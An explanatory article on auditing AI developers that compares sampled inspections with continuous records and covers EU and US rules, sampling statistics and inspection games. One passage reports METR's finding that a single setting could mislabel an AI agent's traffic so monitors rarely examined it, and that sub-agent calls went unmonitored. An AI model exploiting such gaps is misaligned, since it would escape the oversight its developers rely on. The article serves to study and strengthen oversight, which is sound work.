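# Audits of AI systems: sampled inspections and continuous operational records compared

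## What an AI audit checks and where its evidence comes from

An audit is a systematic examination in which an independent party gathers evidence about an organisation and judges whether its statements are true or its conduct meets a standard. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. An AI audit applies the same procedure to a company that builds or runs artificial intelligence, covering its models, the software around them, and how staff decide what to release. The auditor can visit at chosen times and examine a sample of items to infer the state of the rest, or can rely on records that the company's systems produce as they run. The company can prepare for a visit, and it controls the systems that produce the records, so the auditor needs to verify evidence from either source.

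### The parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. The *auditee* is the organisation being audited, here the developer or operator of an AI system. The *auditor* is the party that checks it, called an *inspector* when acting for a public authority. The auditor checks *claims*, which are statements about a system or practice that are specific enough to be false. For example, "Every release passed the misuse test" is a claim, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be one.

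A claim is of little use without a criterion, a rule for deciding whether the facts support it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that Black defendants suffered more false positives, meaning that the tool more often wrongly marked them as likely to reoffend. The tool's developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in every group. Both sides used the same underlying data but tested for different kinds of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

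The weakest audit evidence is the auditee's own word, which auditors call a representation, and the strongest is what the auditor observed or measured directly. The mix determines how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and a good audit report states that confidence as an *assurance level*. Auditors in other industries already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale for the companies that build the most capable models. Three weeks of testing through an API (the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model) can support the conclusion that the testers found no sign of a dangerous ability, but not that the company has no other, riskier model. The public misreads financial audits in a similar way, believing that a clean audit rules out fraud when the auditor agreed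 to do less than that. Financial auditors call this misunderstanding the expectations gap.

### How an audit differs from a test or a self-assessment

A capability test measures what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scoring the answers. Brundage and colleagues classify this as evaluation, and use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. The audits they propose combine the two. A test score alone doesn't show whether the tested model is the one customers use, whether the developer ran the same test on the next version, or whether a poor result would have stopped the release. Outside work on AI has so far been mostly evaluation, partly because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers have seldom made claims specific enough to verify.

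When a developer assesses its own systems, its staff know them best and can see everything, but they work for a company that is also trying to ship a product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification. Many companies have an internal audit team with some distance from the product teams, but Verma and colleagues note that such teams rarely share their results outside the company and that outsiders do not regard them as independent. An outside auditor is independent but usually lacks the access that staff have, and much of the difficulty in designing an AI audit is getting both.

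### One claim, checked in two ways

Suppose a developer runs an AI assistant for the public, makes 1,000 changes to it in a year, and claims that every change passed a safety check before it went live. A sensible definition of "change" covers a newly trained model, a rewording of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a looser threshold on the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and permission to use a new tool such as a web browser. The safety check is a fixed set of harmful requests, and the assistant passes if it refuses nearly all of them.

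In a *sampled inspection*, the auditor examines selected items, systems or days and infers the state of the rest. For example, the auditor might visit in March, select 60 of the 1,000 changes made to an AI system in the past year, and ask for the test result for each. The auditor then compares the version tested with the version that went live, and perhaps reruns a few tests. If all 60 are in order, most of the other 940 probably are too, provided that the developer did not influence which 60 were selected.

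*Continuous evidence generation* means that systems produce compliance evidence automatically while people build, change and use them. In the example, the release software logs the time, version and test result each time a change goes live. Each entry is an *operational record*, which is a log entry, measurement or decision record that comes from ordinary work rather than being made for a particular audit. The auditor receives the entries as they arrive, and a short program flags any change without a passing test result.

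The visit also depends on a record, because the auditor drew the 60 changes from a list the developer supplied. If an engineer altered the filter by hand without logging it, the change can't appear in the sample or trigger the flag. Such a list lacks what auditors call *completeness*, which means that every event that should have been recorded was recorded.

### Three choices behind the two labels

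The designer of an audit can choose separately how often to collect evidence, how much to collect, and whether the company or an independent party produces it. The two methods therefore need not differ in all three respects, with sampled inspections providing occasional, partial and independent evidence and continuous records providing constant, total and company-made evidence.

The most visible difference between audits is their timing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists assessments that take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after a particular event, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion, with continuous assessment as a further option. Timing doesn't determine how much an audit covers, since an inspector who visits once can still check every change made in a particular week, and constant monitoring often relies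 on samples. In one scheme the paper describes, AI models grade large quantities of an assistant's conversations, while people read only a small share of them.

Audits also differ in who produces the evidence and what the auditee knows in advance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) separates foreknowledge from frequency by setting up several model auditors over twelve rounds. One audits rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11, and another audits four rounds chosen pseudo-randomly. Both audit equally often, but a company that has noticed the regular pattern can behave well every third round and do as it likes in between.

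Applied to the assistant, the choices combine in ways that the two labels hide:

| Arrangement | When | How much | Who produces the evidence, and what the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced annual visit | Once a year | 60 of 1,000 changes | The developer prepares files for a date it knows |
| Unannounced visit | Any day | Every change from one week | The auditor copies existing records; the developer learns of the visit at the door |
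| Automatic release log | Constantly | Every change that goes through the release software | The developer's software writes entries that it knows the auditor will see |
| Random retests | Throughout the year | One change in twenty | The auditor reruns the check; the developer cannot tell which change is next |

Monitoring can run continuously and still miss important events if it has gaps in coverage. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the software that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR also found a bug that left calls made by sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) entirely unmonitored.

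### From audit sampling to continuous auditing

Both methods come from accounting. Auditors cannot examine every transaction at a large company, so they learned to test a selection and draw conclusions about the accounts as a whole. This practice, called audit sampling, suited paper ledgers and yearly reports, but by the late 1980s large companies were keeping their books in databases that changed all day.

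*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; first published in 1989) proposes embedded audit modules, sections of code inside a company's application programs that capture information of interest to an auditor as the programs run. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes a working system that AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the company's internal auditors, who had to deal with large real-time systems that left no paper records.

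The system described in *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) sent copies of key management reports over a network to an independent workstation, where software extracted figures and compared them with standards. For a billing system, one rule held that the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that had failed error checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. If a figure differed too much from its standard, an alarm went off, and the more serious alarms went to the auditor or to top management. Tests that auditors had performed once a year now ran daily, and the auditor stepped in only when something looked wrong, which Vasarhelyi calls audit by exception. An audit of the assistant can apply the same idea by checking that the number of changes that went live equals the number of passing test results, and having a person look into any mismatch.

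Vasarhelyi called this arrangement measurement and distinguished it from monitoring, a more ambitious one in which the audit code sits inside the audited system. Monitoring can trace more, but it intrudes on the system and may slow it down. He acknowledged that even measurement took more work to start than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds. The approach still spread. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of the responding firms used some form of it.

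AT&T's auditors were employees of the company whose systems they watched, and the main worry was an undetected error in a very large computer system. An outside auditor of an AI developer, however, also has to consider that someone at the developer may want the record to show no problems.

### Why findings about AI systems age quickly

Yearly inspections work tolerably for things that change little between visits, but AI products change a lot. Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for changes around a model that make an earlier finding outdated or incomplete, even when the model itself is the same. Engineers edit the system prompt, relax a filter, swap in a different safety classifier, connect a new tool, or route some users' requests to another model. Any of these changes can alter what an AI assistant will do for someone with bad intentions, so a finding about the configuration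 in March may not hold for later ones.

Outsiders may not even know that a change took place. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit on commercial language models repeatedly over 13 months, making 248,400 requests in all. The models played a venture investor deciding how much to invest in a start-up. Within each part of the study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Facchini could repeat it in the same way on only one of them, because the providers had retired two and stopped offering another through the original access route.

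The remaining model, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the same name and received the same prompts, but its overall pattern of bias had shifted. A joint test of nine effects gave p = 0.005, meaning a difference this large would occur about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. For instance, the extra money for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence that three of the four models disappeared. No single effect is significant under the stricter of Facchini's tests, and it is impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it serves it. The preference for elite universities persisted in every run, so a regulator relying on the 2025 audit would have known the direction of that bias but misjudged its size.

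Developers also run many versions of a system at once. Brundage and colleagues list intermediate versions from training, research models that never leave the company, previews for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship can assess it correctly and still give a misleading picture of the company, an error they call portfolio blindness. In the running example, the claim concerns the deployed assistant, so it doesn't cover the version that the developer's own engineers use, which may have access to the company's code and computers, unless that version is explicitly included.

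Companies often keep the yearly internal audit and automate part of the remaining audit work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that findings at AI developers can become outdated before the internal audit team can revisit them. Continuous auditing finds problems as they arise and spares staff repeated requests for logs and walkthroughs. But it requires monitoring infrastructure, engineers to maintain it, and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. The paper recommends it mainly for controls on whole systems, where audit results become outdated fastest.

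In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that third-party assessments were still one-off "snapshots". Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days, and developers frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. Some updates came during an evaluation and invalidated the existing results. By September 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, most outside evaluations still tested a saved version of a model through an API. The first two evaluations in which evaluators worked inside a developer had taken place that year; one lasted three weeks and the other six days.

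## What laws and agreements now require

Two European Union laws combine periodic audits with continuous records. In the United States, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, while New York and California rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but they face no fine if they don't.

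### The Digital Services Act applies both methods to the same platforms

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 to regulate online platforms. It mostly concerns the moderation of posts rather than AI models, but it has subjected the largest platforms to both a yearly audit and a running record for several years.

When a video platform takes down a clip, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement gives the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, and whether software found the clip or made the decision. Under Article 24(5), the platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission for a public database. It must do so without undue delay after each decision, so entries arrive all day. The largest platforms have had this duty since August 2023, and all others except small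 companies since February 2024. Anyone can search the database, and researchers have used it to check what platforms report about their own moderation.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an independent audit at least once a year for platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

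The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything less than "positive", the company has a month to say what it will fix or justify making no changes. The Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information from the published version.

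The audit covers things that the database cannot show. The database has no entry for a harmful post that the platform left up, because Article 17 covers only restrictions. It also doesn't contain the platform's yearly assessment of the risks that its own design creates, which the auditor must examine. Sending statements to the database is itself one of the audited duties, so an auditor can sample removals from the platform's internal systems and look for the matching entries. A very large platform that breaches either duty can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

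### Logs and audits under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its logging requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people by their faces. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the events should help reveal when a system has become risky or changed substantially. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have more room to decide which events are relevant.

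Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control. The provider may then delete them unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer storage, so an auditor who inspects once a year, in December, may find nothing from before June. Authorities can obtain the logs with a reasoned request, but the Act gives the public no access to them.

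Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after its release to judge whether it still complies with the law. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. This monitoring produces continuous evidence, but the evidence is not independent because the provider runs the monitoring itself.

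Annex VII provides for an independent check by a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. At this stage it has full access to the training, validation and testing data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Later it carries out periodic audits to confirm that the provider still follows the approved quality management system, and for these it has access to the premises where design, development and testing take place. The annex does not set how often these audits happen.

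Few AI systems will go through this procedure. It is compulsory mainly for biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the official technical standards. Providers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list, including hiring software, assess their own systems. AI that is part of an already regulated product, such as a toy or a lift, generally follows that product's certification procedure.

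None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

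The public assistant in the running example would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, unless someone offered it for a listed use such as screening job applicants. The general-purpose model behind it falls under a separate chapter of the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access through an API or to the source code. It can use this power when the developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, but the article sets no yearly cycle and requires no continuous stream of records.

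### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

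The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act's audit requirement applies to developers of such models that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, each must hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and handles their use inside the company. The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor will apply, and a vague framework gives the auditor little to test.

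The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. It does not specify whether "materials" includes the model itself, live logs or interviews with staff. The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor, such as review on its own premises and restrictions on taking notes or on copying, keeping or removing documents. These restrictions protect secrets valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. They can also weaken the audit, because an auditor who cannot keep a copy of this year's log cannot check next year whether someone has altered it.

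The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations, assess internal controls, and explain the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. The act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, but does not clearly entitle the state to demand them.

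Incident reports are in a different section of the act, so the required audit doesn't directly cover them. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping control and causing a death, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both arrive during the year, but neither is an operational record, because staff write them for the state and decide what to include.

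Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A developer can be fined for failing to hire an auditor or for breaking its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's 6% ceiling for platforms would allow a $30 million fine for a company of that size.

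### New York and California rely on disclosure

California acted first, with SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same thresholds as the Illinois act and requires a nearly identical framework. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

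SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to check any of this, though the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they report. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now, the state relies mostly on developers' own documents and on reports from the public and whistleblowers. Penalties are also modest, at no more than $1 million per violation.

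The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, follows the same pattern and contains no audit duty. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the corresponding provision in California's law. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the fines match those in Illinois. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could therefore ask for something closer to continuous records without new legislation.

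### The White House accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding.

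The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first compliance review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

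The order of these steps means a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will use to judge its controls. It is also unclear whether the auditor's work is periodic or continuous. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, which a periodic examination could do. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean continuous work. Each company will presumably settle this in its contract with the auditor.

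Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticised the accord for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. A firm might also review controls it had helped to design. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and the December deadlines did not close it. Her remedy is more debatable. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither background automatically qualifies someone for the whole job, so strict accreditation could exclude some of the people who best understand how the models behave.

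Illinois law forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, bars fees that depend on the findings, and requires experience with experts in frontier model safety. It has no equivalent of the EU's twelve-month and ten-year limits. California enacted two laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from January 1, 2027, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

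AB 1405 prohibits people and companies not on the registry from offering or conducting AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Its publisher, Transparency Coalition, is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. California will thus regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Several signatories of the White House accord have their headquarters in California, so the registry may also affect whom they can hire.

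| Rule | Method | Who is covered | Starting date | Highest fine | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Both: yearly audit and a database entry for each restriction | Audit: services with 45 million monthly EU users. Database: all platforms except small companies | August 2023 for the largest; February 2024 for other platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover | The public sees the database and an edited audit report; regulators see the full report |
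| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Both: logs and monitoring for all, periodic outside audits for a few | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Authorities on request; notified bodies where one is involved |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | The auditor sees unredacted material; the state and public see a redacted report |
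| New York RAISE Act | Neither: disclosures and incident reports | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | The state receives incident and risk reports; the public sees frameworks and model reports |
| California SB 53 | Neither: disclosures and incident reports | Same thresholds | January 1, 2026 | $1 million | As in New York |
| White House accord | External auditor with no set interval, plus internal monitoring | Six signatories | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | None | The company's board committee |

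### What the rules leave open

An auditor who knows the law still has to decide when to visit, which items to examine and whether the records are complete. Companies can generally expect advance notice, because they hire the auditor and help set the timetable. In the running example, the developer could use the weeks before the visit to find changes that had skipped the safety check and test them late. The EU's medical device regulation, as adopted in 2017, required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and not to disclose the plan for such visits to the manufacturer. Annex VII of the AI Act also relies on notified bodies but contains no such rule. The Illinois act neither requires nor forbids unannounced checks, so an auditor would have to negotiate for them.

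The Digital Services Act goes furthest in settling who chooses the sample. A supplementary regulation that the Commission adopted in October 2023 makes the auditor responsible for its sampling method and requires the auditor to justify the sample's size and selection in its report. The Illinois act has only a general instruction to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That instruction helps an auditor who insists on selecting the 60 changes itself, since financial auditors normally select their own samples. But the developer could reply that a smaller set of files it had picked was all that was "reasonably necessary", and the act has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

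The laws give the least guidance on whether records are complete. The AI Act requires logs but doesn't prescribe a test for missing events, and providers that assess themselves have no outside auditor to run such a test. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor can compare a platform's internal list of removals with its database entries, but the internal list also comes from the platform. Illinois doesn't require operational logs, so an auditor there could read every document the developer holds and still miss an unlogged change to the assistant's filter.

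## How many items to inspect, and how often

An auditor who is free to choose the sample still has to decide how large it should be. In the running example, a developer made 1,000 changes to its AI assistant in a year, and the auditor checks 60 of them. Suppose ten changes went live without the safety check. A random sample of 60 has a 46% chance of including at least one of those ten. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of 258.

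Both percentages are *detection probabilities*, meaning the chance that an audit finds at least one violation, given how many there are. The basic formulas assume that the auditor draws at random from a complete list and recognises every violation in the sample.

### The chance of finding a violation

Let p be the share of items that violate a rule. An item drawn at random complies with probability 1 − p. On a long list, one draw hardly changes the odds for the next, so a sample of n items contains no violation with probability (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is the remainder:

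1 − (1 − p)^n

To size a sample, the auditor picks an acceptable chance of missing every violation, such as 5%, sets (1 − p)^n equal to it, and solves for n, where p is the share of items that violate the rule and n is the sample size. For a 5% chance, n is log(0.05) / log(1 − p), rounded up. If 1% of items violate the rule, that is 299 items. The length of the list doesn't matter as long as it is much longer than the sample, so the auditor needs 299 conversations whether the list contains a million or a billion.

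Each compliant item the auditor draws from a short list raises the share of violations among the remaining items, so 258 changes are enough when exactly 10 of 1,000 violate the rule.

The rarer a failure is, the more items an auditor must inspect to find it. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, an auditor needs about 3 million randomly chosen uses for a 95% chance of seeing one. A service that handles ten million uses a day would produce about ten such answers daily. People cannot read 3 million conversations, so the auditor would need software to screen them, or would have to provoke failures deliberately.

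### What a clean sample shows

If a random sample of n items contains no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the formula above, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For 60 clean changes the limit is about 5%. On a list of exactly 1,000 changes, the precise limit is 47 violations, because with 48 or more a sample of 60 would come back clean less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that at least 95% of changes passed the safety check, but not that every change passed. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the developer is within the limit. To calculate that probability, the auditor would also need an estimate of how likely violations were before the audit began.

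A clean sample is especially weak evidence against a single serious violation. If only one of 1,000 changes skipped the check, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to examine 950 changes to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### The formula that nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Its 1982 technical manual gives inspectors a formula for short lists:

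n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of violations the inspectors want to detect, and β is the chance they accept of missing all of them. A sample of n items covers a fraction n/N of the list, so it misses each violation with probability 1 − n/N. It misses all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

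For ten violations among 1,000 changes and a 5% chance of missing all ten, the formula gives a sample of 259, one more than the exact answer. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it ignores that if the sample misses one violation, all the sampled items come from the other 999, which slightly raises the chance of catching the next violation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact sample is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to nuclear inspections.

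The difficult choice is d, the number of items assumed to have been tampered with. In one example from the IAEA manual, a fuel plant has 12,000 items that each contain 20 kg of uranium, and inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. They assume that someone hiding the loss would tamper with as few items as possible, which means emptying 75, so the formula gives a sample of 470, or 4% of the items. A second plant has 360 containers that each hold 0.375 kg of plutonium, and inspectors want to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one nuclear explosive. Someone could hide that loss by emptying only about 21 containers, so inspectors must check 48, or 13% of the containers.

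An auditor of an AI developer can choose d in the same way, by deciding the smallest number of violations that would matter. If each untested change adds a little risk, a d of 10 may be sensible. If a single untested model could help someone build a biological weapon, d is 1 and the formula gives a sample of 95% of the list, so the auditor might as well check every item.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes aim for less than a 95% chance of detecting a diversion. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a target of 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50% for material that needs more processing before it could be used in a weapon. If a power station has 100 fuel assemblies and a diverter would need 15 of them, inspectors can check five to have a 50% chance of detection.

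### How often to visit

The same reasoning works for time if the items on the list are days. Suppose an auditor visits on four days drawn at random from the year and can see only what is happening on the day. The chance of catching a violation that lasts one day is 4/365, or about 1%. For a violation that lasts 30 days, the chance of missing it is about 92% on each visit and about 71% across all four, which leaves a 29% chance of detection. A 95% chance of detection would take 34 visits for the 30-day violation and 347 for the one-day violation.

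These odds are much better if violations leave traces. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the chance of detecting an event depends on how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose a one-day violation leaves an entry in a log that the developer keeps for six months, the minimum that the EU AI Act will set for high-risk systems. An auditor who makes four random visits in a year then has about a 94% chance of finding the entry. This assumes that the six months fall within that year, that the developer has left the log intact, and that the auditor reads all of it.

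### Why a predictable schedule fails

All these figures depend on the developer not knowing the dates. If visits are always on the first Monday of a quarter, the chance of catching a one-day violation on any other day drops from 1% to zero.

Mathematicians study this conflict with *inspection games*, models in which an inspector decides when to look and the inspected party decides when to break a rule, each anticipating the other. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed an early one for the RAND Corporation to work out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance.

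Random timing is not enough if the inspected party can count the visits, as it can in Dresher's game. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out the inspector's best plan. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over two months, and the developer gains as much from an undetected violation as it loses from a detected one. If the inspector chooses the month by tossing a coin, a developer that sees the visit happen in the first month can safely break the rule in the second. The inspector does better by visiting in the first month with a probability of one third, because an unused visit still deters a violation in the second month.

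The four random days have the same weakness, since a developer that knows the quota can relax after the fourth visit. An auditor can avoid this by deciding at random each morning, with a 4-in-365 chance of a visit, so past visits don't help the developer predict the next one. The auditor would still average four visits a year, but about 2% of years would have none, so the contract might guarantee a minimum.

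The auditor has to keep the inspection dates secret but can announce the probability of an inspection. Avenhaus and colleagues call it leadership when the inspector publishes a random strategy and commits to it before the inspected party decides what to do. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits does better than one who doesn't, because the inspected party obeys the rule as long as the inspector has inspections left. The commitment has to be credible, so the inspector needs a randomising device whose probabilities the inspected party can verify.

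### How large the penalty must be

Whether random inspections deter depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Let g be the gain from an undetected violation, b the penalty for a detected one, and q the probability of detection. A violation has an expected value of (1 − q)g − qb, while compliance is worth zero. The violation doesn't pay if its expected value is negative, which happens when

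q > g/(g + b)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition as an upper limit on the chance of escaping detection. Suppose a developer could gain $10 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. To deter the early release, inspectors would have to check 91% of the time if the fine were $1 million, the most that New York's RAISE Act allows for a first violation, but only 10% of the time if it were $90 million.

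The condition assumes that a developer loses the gain if it is caught. But a company that released a model early might keep the customers it won. The expected value of the violation is then g − qb, so deterrence requires q to exceed g/b, the ratio that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses. In that case, a fine no larger than the gain never deters, even if inspectors check everything.

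| Penalty, for a gain of $10 million | Inspection rate needed if the developer loses the gain | Inspection rate needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | No rate is enough |
| $10 million | 50% | No rate is enough |
| $30 million | 25% | 33% |
| $90 million | 10% | 11% |

The condition also gives the fine needed for a given inspection schedule. Suppose a developer stands to gain $10 million from a violation and would lose that gain if caught. Four random visits a year catch a 30-day violation 29% of the time, so a fine of about $24 million would deter it. For a one-day violation that leaves no trace, the fine would have to be about $900 million. If the one-day violation left an entry in a reliable six-month log, the visits would catch it 94% of the time, and a $1 million fine would be enough.

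A large fine does not guarantee that inspectors will visit often enough. Suppose an inspection costs a regulator $100,000 and the regulator values each violation it discovers at $1 million. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least one visit in ten finds a violation. In the standard game, where the regulator does not commit to an inspection rate in advance, violations therefore settle at 10% whatever the fine, and a higher fine only allows the regulator to visit less often.

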